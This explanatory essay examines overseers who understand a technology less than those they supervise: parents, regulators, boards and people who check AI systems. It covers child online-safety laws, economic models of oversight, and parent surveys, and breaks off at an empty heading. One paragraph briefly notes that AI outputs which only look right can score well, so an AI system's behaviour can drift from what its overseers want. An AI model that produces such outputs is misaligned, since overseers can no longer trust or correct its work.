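# When Those Overseeing a Technology Understand It Less Than Its Users

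## Who oversees whom, and what they do not understand

A parent tells a 13-year-old that she may use a short-video app for an hour a day, that her account must stay private, and that she may not exchange messages with people she has never met. The child uses the app every day, but the parent has never opened it and so does not know whether strangers can write to a private account, what the child sees during that hour, or how easily she could open a second account under another name. The child knows much of this, and the people who built the app know more.

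Like the parent, regulators, legislators, judges and company directors oversee people and organisations that understand a technology better than they do. Many people who check the work of AI systems are in the same position. An overseer is a person or body with the authority and duty to supervise someone or something. A competence gap exists when the overseer understands the technology less well than the users, company or system being supervised. Such gaps are ordinary, and few defence ministers, for example, can fly a jet. But digital technology widens them quickly. The UK government's *Growing up in the online world* says children's lives are changing "sometimes quicker than families, schools or support services can respond".

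Child online safety has a long record of this kind of oversight. The American law on children's online privacy dates from 1998. In *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, Perrino (2026) counts more than 60 countries that were formally exploring limits on children's use of social media by October 2026.

### What the parent would need to know about the app

A recommendation algorithm is the program that chooses what appears next on the screen. The app records what a child watches, searches for and responds to. The program uses that record to estimate how likely she is to watch or respond to each video it could show, and puts the most likely first. The app then adds her reaction to the record. The system gets better at holding her attention as it gathers more data about her. *Five years of the Children's Code*, a review of British rules by the children's charity 5Rights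 Foundation, makes this point about platforms generally. Even a conscientious mother who downloads the app to see what it is like gets a feed built from her own behaviour, so she learns rather little about her daughter's feed.

A default setting is the state a feature stays in until somebody changes it, such as an account that starts out private or location-sharing that starts out switched off. Defaults matter because people leave them alone. Many children never change theirs, according to *Default settings*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator.

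Parental controls are software that lets a parent limit, filter or watch a child's use of a device or service. Examples in the ICO's *Parental controls* include time limits and bedtimes, access to approved sites only, restrictions on in-app purchases, and tracking of the child's location. A control works only if a parent finds it, understands it and turns it on, as Posos Devrani (2026) points out in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*. A protective default, which may sit in the same menu, works even if the parents do nothing. Controls therefore depend on the competence of the parent, who is the person in the household most likely to lack it.

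Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, such as estimating it from a face or checking an identity document. The weakest form is to ask users their age and accept the answer. A study of 70 platforms found 12 forms of age assurance in use, but 11 platforms still relied only on the user's word, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Many other protections depend on age assurance, because a service with safer default settings for children will not apply them to a 13-year-old it has classified as an adult.

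### Four relationships

The rules at home are one layer of supervision over the app. A regulator oversees the company, a board oversees the managers who run it, and if the app includes a chatbot, someone has to oversee that too. In each case, one party has authority over another that holds much of the knowledge. Their interests diverge much more in some cases than in others.

Parent and child are the closest of these pairs. The parent has wide authority, which the child will outgrow, but the child uses the app every day. Both want the child to be safe, but they disagree about privacy, friends and evening screen time, and the child is sometimes right. The ICO warns that persistent monitoring may diminish a child's sense of private space, especially as the child matures. It expects services to show the child a clear sign, such as a lit-up icon, while a parent is watching.

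The gap in understanding is wider between a regulator and a platform. A statute gives the regulator its authority and sets the limits of that authority. In the European Union, for instance, the European Commission supervises the very largest platforms and national authorities supervise the others (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The company has the code, the usage records and the results of its own experiments. It also has a commercial reason to prefer some answers about its product over others, since a feature that keeps children on the app longer can both raise revenue and do harm. Legislators, who write the statute, and judges, who apply it, are also overseers, and they are usually less familiar with the technology than the regulator is.

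A company's board can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but its members typically meet only several times a year and learn about the product largely from papers that management has prepared. Directors and managers both want the company to prosper, but managers also have bonuses, reputations and favourite projects to protect, which can bias what they tell the board. Unlike the other overseers, the board may also share management's interest in growth, so even a well-informed board may not protect children's safety, for example.

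A human overseer can retrain an AI system, restrict it or switch it off, but may be unable to check some of its work, either because the work is too difficult or because there is too much of it. Developers train such systems to produce outputs that score well, and an answer that only looks right to the person scoring it can score as well as one that is right. The system's behaviour can therefore drift from what its overseers want, whether or not it has interests in the usual sense.

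A competence gap is fairly harmless when the better-informed party wants what the overseer wants. Patients trust surgeons on roughly that basis. The gap becomes a problem when the overseer has to rely on someone who knows more and would gain from a different outcome, and cannot easily tell when their interests conflict.

### Four ways of understanding less

People who complain that parents or politicians "don't understand technology" may have any of four shortcomings in mind: too little practical skill, too little technical expertise, too few facts, or poor judgement of risk. In practice, a person can have one of these shortcomings without the others.

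Fluency is practical skill in using a technology. A fluent 13-year-old can run two accounts, hide a post from selected classmates and edit a video in minutes, but she can also become convinced that a friendly stranger who likes the same band is a girl her own age. Her father may be unable to find the privacy menu and still have the better judgement to ask how she knows who this person is. Teaching him to use the app would narrow the gap in fluency but not the gap in judgement.

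Technical expertise means knowing how the system works internally. The same girl may steer her feed with some skill, by lingering on videos she likes and flicking past the rest, and have no idea how the program ranks videos or what data it keeps. An engineer who has never used the app could explain the ranking method in detail but struggle to navigate the app's menus.

Information asymmetry means that one side holds facts the other lacks, and expertise does not supply those facts. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, encountered this problem when he tried to find out how regulation had changed the services that children use. In *Impact of regulation on children’s digital lives* (2024), he reports that he wrote to 50 companies asking what they had changed, and eight replied, with limited information. He then turned to public announcements by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap and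 counted 128 changes between 2017 and 2024, though he thought companies had probably made others without announcing them. The 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026) reports that only five platforms responded to requests from his follow-up study, and that several large ones cited a lack of resources.

Few people could have been better qualified than Wood to interpret the answers, but he did not have them, and more training would not have produced them. As a researcher, he had no legal means of compelling a reply. His experience therefore shows how little an expert can learn when replies are voluntary, but not how much a regulator can learn with statutory powers to demand information.

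Judgement of risk is the hardest of the four to pin down, because someone can have the skill, the expertise and the facts and still get it wrong. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, offered paying subscribers a feature called Solar System, which used planets to rank how close they were to each of their friends. Wood notes that Snap switched it off in April 2024 amid concern that it was adding to children's anxiety. Snap knew the feature and its users at least as well as any outsider did. It is difficult to tell from outside whether its staff misjudged the effect on a teenager who saw that she ranked low, or foresaw it and gave it too little weight. Poor judgement and divergent interests can lead to the same product, which is a problem for an overseer because advice might correct poor judgement but would do little about divergent interests.

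### From parental consent to company duties

The main child-safety laws differ in who is expected to understand the technology. The year given is when the law passed for the American law and the UK's Online Safety Act, and when the rules came fully into force for the other three.

- 1998: The US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Under the rule that implemented it from April 2000, services aimed at under-13s, or that knowingly collect their data, must notify parents and obtain "verifiable parental consent" first, as the Federal Register's *Children’s Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) recounts.
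- 2021: The UK's Age-Appropriate Design Code began to bind in full, after a 12-month transition that the ICO's *Background to the Children’s Code* dates from 2 September 2020. Online services that children are likely to use must set privacy to high by default, unless they can show a compelling reason not to.
- 2023: The UK's Online Safety Act became law on 26 October. It makes companies legally responsible for assessing and managing risks to their users, especially children, as the communications regulator explained that day in Ofcom's *Creating a safer life online for people in the UK* (2023); the duties themselves arrived in stages, with those on illegal content applying from March 2025.
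- 2024: The EU's Digital Services Act took full effect. Its Article 28 obliges all but the smallest platforms open to minors to take proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security, and the Act also bans advertising to minors based on profiling.
- 2025: Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December. Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to keep younger children from holding accounts risk fines of up to A$54.6 million, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*, a page from the country's online safety regulator, though most under-16s were still using accounts in the first few months.

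The central obligation COPPA imposed on companies was to ask a parent for permission. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency that enforces the law, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the primary goal was "to place parents in control" of the information that websites collect from young children. How useful that control is depends largely on how well the parent understands what the company plans to do with the data.

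The later laws depend much less on what parents understand. The British and European ones impose design duties, which legally require a company to make its product or its default settings safer for children. Australia chose a minimum-age rule, which requires platforms to keep children below a given age from holding accounts. Families face no penalty if a child gets through, and the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* places the responsibility on the platforms. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, argued for company duties with a comparison to cars in the European Commission's *Statement by President von der Leyen* (2026): "We do not expect parents to fit airbags at home." It is sensible enough to put the duty on the manufacturer, which has the expertise and the test data.

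Governments were still moving in this direction at the end of 2026. In December the British government laid regulations to bar under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms from 26 May 2027. According to its *Childhood first* (2026), it also plans to limit livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s, and will exempt a service only if the industry makes the case that it is safe. But outright bans remain rare. Perrino counts only seven countries that have put one into practice, and finds a wider preference for requiring safe design.

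Lawmakers and platforms still give parents a role in supervising children's accounts. Brazil's law of March 2026 requires platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to those of their parents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. In September the European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which would let 13- and 14-year-olds use social media only through what Galissaire calls a "mini account", set up and supervised by a parent or guardian. The largest platforms have also been moving in this direction voluntarily. LSE reports that between 2024 and 2026 the most common kind of safety change at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat was a tool for users to operate, such as parental controls, whereas earlier it had been a safer default.

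Where the duty does pass to the company, a regulator, rather than the mother, has to work out whether the company has made the app safe for her daughter. The competence gap is then between the regulator and the company, which still holds most of the evidence.

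## What theory says an overseer who knows less can do

Economists call the regulator's difficulty a principal-agent problem. The principal (here the regulator) wants something done, and the agent (the company) is supposed to do it but knows more about what is going on. One part of the problem is information asymmetry, also called hidden information. For example, only the company knows how many 11-year-olds hold accounts. The other part is hidden action, which is conduct the principal cannot observe, such as how hard the company's engineers have tried to keep 11-year-olds out.

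Better results don't always indicate more effort, even when more effort always improves results, so an overseer who responds to hidden action by rewarding results can be misled. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives an example in which an agent chooses an effort between 0 and 0.9, luck adds either 0 or 1, and the profit is the sum of the two. A profit of 0.1 can only come from an effort of 0.1 and no luck, while a profit of 1.0 can only come from luck and no effort. A principal who understands the business might therefore sensibly pay more for the smaller profit, but one who doesn't would reward the agent for making no effort. Overseers of platforms can make the same mistake. If a platform receives fewer complaints from children, its staff may have made it safer, or they may have moved the complaint button where users can't find it.

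### Approving what one cannot judge

An overseer usually has the right to say no, and it is tempting to think that this right gives her control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the two. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model a principal and an agent face several projects that look identical until somebody studies them. The principal has one favourite and the agent may have another. She learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the agent learns enough to recommend his favourite with probability e. Her best project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. The fraction α measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her own study, she can expect

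EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The first term covers cases in which the overseer understands the projects and picks her own, and the second covers cases in which she doesn't understand them and approves what the agent proposes.

Suppose that B is 100, α is 0.6 and the agent is well informed nine times in ten. A principal who understands the projects 80% of the time can expect about 91. One who understands them 10% of the time can expect about 59, including roughly 49 from approving proposals she cannot evaluate. If she refused those proposals, she would be left with 10. Rubber-stamping is therefore her best policy and need not reflect laziness or corruption. She keeps the formal authority, but the agent has most of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole add that an overloaded principal ends up in the same position because she has too little time to study each decision.

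All this assumes that the agent's preferred project is, on average, better for the principal than no project. That is reasonable when a division manager proposes a new factory, but much less so when a platform proposes a feature that might harm children. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one project would hurt the principal. Even if she doesn't know which one, she can then use her veto by withholding approval until the agent produces checkable evidence that his proposal is not the harmful one.

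Closer supervision also has drawbacks in this model. An agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole also find that when interests diverge enough, a subordinate withholds information that would help his superior investigate, because she might use it to overrule him. An agent who cannot be overruled has no such reason to stay silent. Similarly, a 13-year-old might not tell her mother, who can delete the app, about a message from a stranger, but might tell an aunt, who can't.

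### What inspections can deter

Tax inspectors are in a simpler position than Aghion and Tirole's principal, since both sides know in advance what counts as cheating. The same is true of many child-safety rules, at least on paper. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that deterring a calculating offender depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so a government can save on enforcement by inspecting less and imposing larger fines. His argument needs amending when the inspector is not very good at telling who has broken the rule.

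Take a firm that gains g by breaking a rule. The overseer inspects it with probability a and can impose a fine F. When she inspects a firm that has broken the rule, she catches the violation with probability d. When she inspects a firm that has complied, she wrongly fines it with probability f. A violator therefore gains g and expects to pay adF, while a compliant firm gains nothing and still expects to pay afF. Compliance pays when

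a(d − f)F ≥ g.

The fine deters violations only through the difference between d and f, which measures how well the overseer can tell a violation from compliance. The table gives examples with a gain of 1 and a fine of 10.

| Overseer | Catches a violation (d) | Wrongly fines a compliant firm (f) | Inspections needed | What a compliant firm then expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.05 | about 13% of the time | 0.07 |
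| Novice | 0.3 | 0.2 | every time | 2 |
| Guesser | 0.3 | 0.3 | no number is enough | n/a |

The novice has to inspect about seven and a half times as often as the expert. She could double the fine to 20 and inspect half as often, as Becker would suggest, but the last column would not change. At the point where compliance just pays, a compliant firm expects to lose fg/(d − f), which does not depend on the fine, F. Under the novice, that loss is twice what the firm could have gained by cheating. Some compliant firms would leave the market, and others would go to court, probably with good reason.

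An overseer who guesses deters nobody, because she fines compliant and non-compliant companies equally often. Neither has a reason to change, whether the fine is 10 or Australia's maximum of A$54.6 million. An overseer can even do worse than guess. If well-run companies keep fuller records, a novice may find more to object to in their files than in a careless company's, and her fines will reward carelessness. The model leaves out reputation, conscience and the possibility that a company doesn't know whether it complies. Still, larger fines cannot replace the ability to tell compliance from violation. Legislators who worry that a regulator is ineffective often raise the maximum fine, which is much easier than raising d − f.

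An overseer can raise the difference between d and f by checking a proxy, something easy to check that stands in for what she cares about but cannot judge directly. Suppose the novice cannot tell whether a platform's age checks keep young children out, but can see whether the sign-up page asks for an identity document. She notices a missing request nine times in ten (d = 0.9) and wrongly reports one as missing one time in fifty (f = 0.02). The difference rises from 0.1 to 0.88, and she can now get the request onto every sign-up page by inspecting about 11% of the time.

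But the companies respond to the proxy as well. A platform that keeps young children out gives up a gain of 1. If it can instead spend 0.2 on a page that asks for a document and accepts a photograph of a library card, it will do that and keep the other 0.8. The overseer's records will show nearly perfect compliance. A proxy is only as good as the cheapest way of meeting it, and guessing what that will be takes some technical knowledge.

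### Waiting for complaints

The overseer may do better to get her information from people who already have it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that the US Congress supervised government agencies this way. Critics in the early 1980s thought Congress was neglecting that duty because it did few "police patrols", the paper's term for routine inspection through hearings, field visits and reading documents. The paper argued that Congress had chosen a less demanding method, "fire alarms", which gave citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency was doing and to complain. The people affected do the monitoring at their own expense, Congress acts only when somebody complains, and the prospect of a complaint deters the agency from straying.

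A legislator can learn from an alarm only if she has reason to believe it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that a legislature with full power to reward and punish has still abdicated if it cannot distinguish helpful actions from harmful ones. The guesser in the table is in that position. In their model, an agency proposes a new policy, and an informed group tells the legislator whether it would be better or worse for her than the existing one. The group may be lying. With probability v, somebody else reveals the truth, and if the group lied, it incurs a penalty t.

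If the penalty for lying is 10 and the chance of verification is 0.2, the expected penalty is 2, and the group will not lie to gain less than that. A legislator who is told that a proposal is better than the existing policy cannot be sure that this is true, but she can rule out the possibility that it is only slightly worse, because the group would have had too little to gain from lying. Lupia and McCubbins find that she can also learn from an informant who shares her preferences, or from seeing somebody with inside knowledge spend money or effort on a change, since people seldom do so when the change makes no difference. If there is no penalty, no chance of verification, no shared interest and no such spending or effort, she learns nothing from the group's claim.

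In regulation, overseers may rarely share interests with those who inform them. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that the groups that raise the alarm stand to win or lose from the decision, and that their views will generally be more extreme than those of Congress or the agency. But legislators usually know what these groups want, so they can more easily discount what the groups say. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review later work on biased informants. An informant who complains too readily gets ignored. Complaints also tend to come from only one side. Students, for example, protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but not when he marks them too high.

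This imbalance is a serious problem for age checks. A 17-year-old whom the software mistakes for a child will complain at once, and her parents may too. An 11-year-old whom it mistakes for an adult will say nothing, and her parents may not know she has an account. A regulator that relied on complaints would hear almost entirely about checks that were too strict. Other harms go unreported because the people affected don't recognise them. A girl who believes she is writing to another girl her own age sees nothing to report, and parents cannot report a setting they have never heard of.

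Complaints can also deter useful work. Prendergast's *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* presents evidence from Los Angeles suggesting that police officers responded to increased oversight by fighting less crime, apparently to avoid investigation. A platform in a similar position might remove a useful service for teenagers because it attracts complaints, and keep a more harmful one that doesn't.

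### Making silence count against the company

An overseer who knows very little about a product may still know that its maker has studied it, and can draw conclusions from what the maker chooses not to publish. Milgrom and Grossman each worked out the consequences of that idea in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

Suppose ten platforms each have a different safety score, from 1 (the worst) to 10. Each can prove its own score at no cost, and the regulator treats a silent platform as if it had the average score of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, that average is 5.5, so the five platforms scoring 6 or more gain by publishing. The average of the silent platforms then falls to 3, so the platforms with 4 and 5 publish. The remaining three have an average of 2, so the one with 3 publishes, and then the one with 2 does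 too. Only the worst platform has no reason to publish, so the regulator can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. By treating silence as a sign of a low score, the regulator learns all ten scores without needing to know how to measure safety.

The argument requires that companies cannot lie, that they can prove their statements at little cost, and that the overseer can tell when something is missing. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that, in practice, the first condition requires laws against fraud strong enough to keep companies' statements truthful. Milgrom acknowledges that the last condition is demanding, since in his basic model the listener can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

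The overseer also has to have a decision to make that depends on the company's answer. The companies that ignored Steve Wood's letters lost nothing, because he had no decision to make about them. An overseer who treated every silence as guilt would be unfair to companies that really lacked the resources to reply.

Milgrom also considers a listener who can take in only part of the evidence. If a company has 40 internal studies and a regulator has time for five, the company will probably send the five most favourable. A sceptical regulator will correctly assume that the other 35 are no better than the worst of the five, but she can't tell whether they are nearly as good or alarming.

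An overseer who doesn't know that a danger exists is worse off, because she won't notice that nobody has mentioned it. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist, some of whose customers don't know that its product could be harmful. The larger the share of unaware customers, the less likely the firm is to disclose. Sceptical parents who know about location-tracking may get an answer by asking, but those who have never heard of it will assume the product is safe if the company says nothing.

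The law can make up for individual overseers' lack of scepticism by placing the burden of proof on the informed party. The British government plans to do this by exempting a service from its new limits only if the industry shows that the service is safe. A presumptive ban would do the same by keeping a product off the market until its maker has proved it safe. The overseer then has to judge the proof, which is often easier than discovering the harm herself. When it isn't easier, she is back to approving or refusing more or less at random, and her mistakes partly harm small companies that have safe products but no money for studies.

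### Rival advocates before a lay judge

Judges decide cases about surgery, bridges and software without being surgeons or engineers. In the adversarial systems of Britain and the United States, they rely on the two sides to collect evidence and challenge each other's. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave an economic reason for this arrangement in *Advocates* (1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises and extends their work.

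Investigators' rewards tend to depend on what a judge decides, because outsiders can see the decision more easily than they can assess the evidence. Suppose a regulator asks one investigator to look for evidence both for and against a feature, and pays him only if the feature's legal status changes. Once he finds evidence that the feature harms children, he has earned his reward. Evidence on the other side would cancel that finding and lose him the reward, so he stops looking. If there are two investigators, one for each side, neither has this reason to stop.

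Suppose each search costs 1 and succeeds half the time. An advocate wins if she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens one time in four, so the prize must be at least 4 to cover her costs. Beniers and colleagues show that it can be cheaper to have the advocates search in turn, as when a spending ministry argues for its budget before the finance ministry looks for cuts. The second advocate's reward can then depend on what the first one found. The drawback is a slower decision or a less thorough search.

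In Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing parties, because she can draw her own conclusions from what one party leaves out. An unsophisticated decision maker benefits from hearing several parties, but competition between them is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for it to be enough in models of this type is that, whatever the truth turns out to be, at least one party wants it known.

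That condition can easily fail in disputes about technology. A platform will tell a regulator that its rival's age checks are weak, unless its own have the same weakness. Children would want that shared weakness known, but they are not usually parties to the dispute. Even where both sides are present, one may have far better lawyers. Agmon (2020), in *Undercutting Justice*, argues that a market in legal representation undermines the reasons for having an adversarial system, including its power to uncover the truth.

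The theory also has a gap. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz observe that economists comparing legal systems have studied how the parties produce evidence more than how the court then decides. In the models by Dewatripont and Tirole and by Beniers and colleagues, the judge can understand evidence once somebody has found it. A real judge may face two statisticians who disagree about whether a recommendation algorithm makes teenagers anxious, and believe the one who explains himself better. AI researchers run the same risk when they have two models argue before a weaker judge.

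### Making companies plan their own controls

Complaints, disclosures and rival experts bring information to the overseer, but she can also require the company to use its own knowledge. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer call this approach *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The overseer requires the company to study its operations, identify what could go wrong, write a plan for controlling those risks, and keep records showing that it follows the plan. She does not tell it which equipment to install or what level of harm it may cause.

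Food safety is one of Coglianese and Lazer's main examples. American regulators in the 1990s required seafood, meat and poultry processors to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set limits for each (such as a cooking temperature) and monitor them. Government inspectors could not have written a suitable plan for every plant, because the plants differed too much, and they could not test every chicken. Coglianese and Lazer think the method suits conditions like these, in which firms vary widely and the regulator has difficulty measuring the results. A regulator could prescribe one solution if firms were alike, or set a target and leave the rest to the firms if results were easy to measure.

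Platforms seem to fit the description, and the risk assessments in the UK's Online Safety Act follow the same logic. A company that runs a video app is better placed than any official to list the ways a stranger could reach a child through it.

The approach assumes that the company will look for its own risks honestly. But a thorough assessment costs money, may show that the company should give up revenue, and creates a document that could be used in a lawsuit. A company with little fear of inspection will prefer a plan that reads well but changes nothing, which makes the plan an unreliable proxy for safety. A regulator needs some expertise to notice that a plan omits the most dangerous feature, though less than she would need to write the plan herself. She can also compare the plans of similar companies and ask why one lists a risk that the others leave out.

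### Too early to know, too late to change

All four methods depend on somebody already knowing about the harm or being able to find out. With a new technology, perhaps nobody can. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young it is easy to change, but people cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

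In the inspection model, an early overseer has a small d − f, because she doesn't yet know what a violation would look like, and a late one faces a large g, because companies have much more to lose by complying. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and instead recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken. By that standard, a government should worry less about a default setting, which engineers can reverse, than about letting a whole year group at a school organize its social life on a single app.

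Technology also changes faster than legislatures and courts do, which lawyers call the "pacing problem", a term associated with the American law professor Gary Marchant. Congress passed COPPA in 1998, for example, six years before Facebook existed. The pacing problem arises even when everyone knows what is wrong, because drafting, consultation and litigation take years. This differs from Collingridge's dilemma, in which even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not know which law to pass.

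One objection is that the law does not need to keep up with each product. Legislators did not have to redefine fraud when swindlers moved from the post to email. The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued in a 1996 lecture that lawyers should get their general rules right and apply them to computer networks, instead of inventing a separate law of cyberspace. On this view, a legislature should name the outcome it wants to prevent and let companies, which understand the technology, work out how to prevent it.

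The objection is a good one when the harm is easy to see and trace, as when money disappears from an account. But a teenager's anxiety may build over months, with school, family and the app all contributing. An official who cannot tell how much of it the app caused will miss some guilty companies and blame some innocent ones, as the novice inspector did. The wording of a rule about outcomes also may not clearly cover new products. A law that forbids platforms to let unknown adults write to children would cover any new messaging feature, but a court would still have to decide whether it covers a chatbot that writes like a friendly 14-year-old.

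## Surveys of what parents know about their children's use

A father who forbids his son to use chatbots, like a regulator, can enforce the rule only if he can tell when his son breaks it. Surveys give some idea of how much parents notice, but they measure at least three different things. Some researchers ask people how skilled they are, and others give them a task and score the result. A few ask parents what their children do online and compare their answers with the children's. A good score on one measure is weak evidence of a good score on another.

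### Do parents know that their teenager uses a chatbot?

In September and October 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, along with their parents. McClain, Anderson and colleagues report in *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026) that 64% of the teenagers said they used AI chatbots, but only 51% of the parents said their teenager did. 18% of parents said their teenager did not, and about three in ten were unsure.

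The totals are compatible with every parent who answered yes or no being right. In that case, the parents of the remaining users, who make up 13% of teenagers, would all be among those who were unsure. If some parents said yes when their teenager did not use chatbots, the share of teenagers who use them without their parent knowing must be higher than 13%, by exactly the share of parents who made that mistake. So at least one in five teenagers who use chatbots has a parent who doesn't know it. Pew surveyed a parent and a teenager in each family, so matching their answers would give the actual figure, but McClain and colleagues compare only the totals.

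The comparison also treats the teenagers' answers as true. A boy who lets a chatbot write his essays has a reason to deny using one, and another may claim to use one because his friends do. Ipsos, the polling company that ran the survey, recruited the teenagers through their parents, so some of them may have wondered who would see their answers. Parents also have reasons to answer inaccurately, since few like to admit that they don't know what their child is doing. Researchers call this tendency to give the respectable answer social desirability bias. Pew reduced it by asking parents what was true "as far as you know", which makes it easier to admit uncertainty.

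It is harder for parents to know what their teenager uses a chatbot for than whether they use one, and parents probably care more about the purpose. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the main report on the survey, reports that 57% of teenagers said they had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, and roughly four in ten had never talked to their teenager about chatbots.

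These figures suggest that some teenagers do things their parents would object to, but they don't show how many of those parents know, because Pew asked the teenagers what they had done and the parents what they would accept. They also don't show whether anybody came to harm, since the 12% would include both a lonely 14-year-old comforted by a chatbot and one given terrible advice.

### Confident about the platform, less so about the content

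The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,105 parents of children aged 8 to 14 for the British government over Christmas and New Year 2025–26. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) summarised the results in its *Media Literacy Parents' study*. The main finding was that 80% of parents were confident they knew which platforms their child used, but only 24% were very confident they knew what the child saw there.

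That contrast is misleading, because the 80% includes parents who were only "fairly confident" and the 24% does not. YouGov's *Media Literacy Parents' Study* (2026) reports that 80% of parents were very or fairly confident about the platforms and 73% about the content. For parents who were very confident, the figures were 40% and 24%. Parents are less sure about content on either measure, but the difference is 7 or 16 percentage points, not 56.

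DSIT also describes a clear gap between parents' confidence and what children are exposed to. YouGov questioned only parents, so its survey cannot show whether confident parents were right. DSIT's other evidence came from University College London, where researchers set up TikTok accounts that imitated teenagers and saw the amount of misogynistic content rise fourfold over five days. The experiment shows what a feed can contain, but parents may already know that.

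YouGov asked parents what makes it difficult to discuss online content. Among those whose children use online platforms, a quarter said they weren't always aware of what their child was seeing, more than twice the 11% who said they didn't know enough about platforms or trends.

Parents who wait for their children to tell them about harmful content online will miss most of it. In Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing at least one kind of harmful content in the previous four weeks, most often bullying or hateful material. Asked how they had reacted, 47% said they had ignored it or scrolled past, and only 15% said they had told an adult, up from 10% earlier in 2025.

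In YouGov's survey, 69% of parents said they asked their children at least once a week about what they were watching or engaging with online, and 91% said they asked at least sometimes. But according to DSIT's summary of the research, under half of parents have spoken to their child about their online experiences. Children's accounts are closer to the lower figure. In EU Kids Online (2026), a survey of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries, half said their parents talked to them about what they did online. Some of the difference could come from parents giving answers that make them look good, but some could also come from the wording of the questions. A parent who asks "What are you watching?" while passing through the room has asked about online content, but the child may reasonably not count it as a talk.

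Parents can less easily overstate what they know when a question has a right answer. Ofcom found that 83% of parents knew social media services have a minimum age, but only 32% correctly named 13 as the age most of these services set. Ofcom also found that 62% of parents would not allow their child on social media before the minimum age, but a parent who thinks the minimum is 11 could say this sincerely and still help an 11-year-old open an account. Among children aged 8 to 12, 90% had used at least one service with a minimum age of 13, although some may have been watching YouTube through a parent-supervised account.

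### Why half-skilled parents may worry most

More skilled parents might worry more because they know what can go wrong, or less because they can deal with it. Helsper, Veltri and Livingstone (2024), in *Parental mediation of children's online risks*, looked for both effects in an online survey from early 2015, before TikTok existed. The survey covered 6,400 parents of children aged 6 to 14 in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

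The parents rated their own skills by saying how well 23 statements described them. The statements covered operating devices, finding information, dealing with other people online, creating content and using a mobile phone. The parents then scored each of ten risks from 1 to 7, both for how likely their child was to encounter it and for how harmful that would be. Eight of the risks concerned advertising, spending or personal data. The other two were violent images and nasty treatment by other children, so the study is a poor guide to parents' fears about strangers or self-harm.

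Helsper and colleagues found that more skilled parents thought the risks were less likely. How severe they expected the harm to be followed a pattern the researchers describe as n-shaped, in which parents with average skills expected the most severe harm and both the least and the most skilled expected less. The suggested explanation is that unskilled parents don't know enough to be alarmed, highly skilled parents trust themselves and their children to cope, and those in the middle know about the dangers but doubt that they could handle them.

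This is plausible, but the effect is very small. Allowing the line to bend reduced the unexplained variation in parents' answers by only about 0.2%. The study's fuller model, which also accounts for age, country and other factors, includes only the square of the skill score, with a positive sign. On its own, that term produces a line that keeps rising, so the falling half of the n-shaped curve is less certain than the paper's summary suggests.

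Helsper and colleagues did not independently measure the dangers the children faced, so even a pronounced n-shaped pattern would not show which parents were right. The relaxed experts may be well informed or complacent. The researchers also surveyed each parent only once, and nobody in the study took a course, so they could not test whether the pattern holds as people learn. If it does, a short course might make an unskilled parent more anxious before it made her more capable.

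Parents' skill also had little to do with what they did about their children's media use, which researchers call parental mediation. Mediation can be enabling, which means talking, sharing and guiding, or restrictive, which means limits and bans. Helsper and colleagues also count monitoring and filtering software as enabling. More skilled parents did slightly more of both kinds. Enabling mediation was linked more than three times as strongly to parents' sense of control over online threats as to their skill, and parents who felt in control imposed fewer restrictions. But parents can feel in control when they aren't, for example because their child is good at hiding things.

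The same problem affects parents' estimates of how likely the risks are. The best predictor of a parent's estimate was whether, as far as the parent knew, the child had encountered such risks in the past year. If most children keep quiet about what they see, as Ofcom's figures suggest, their parents will underestimate the risks.

### Are children digital natives?

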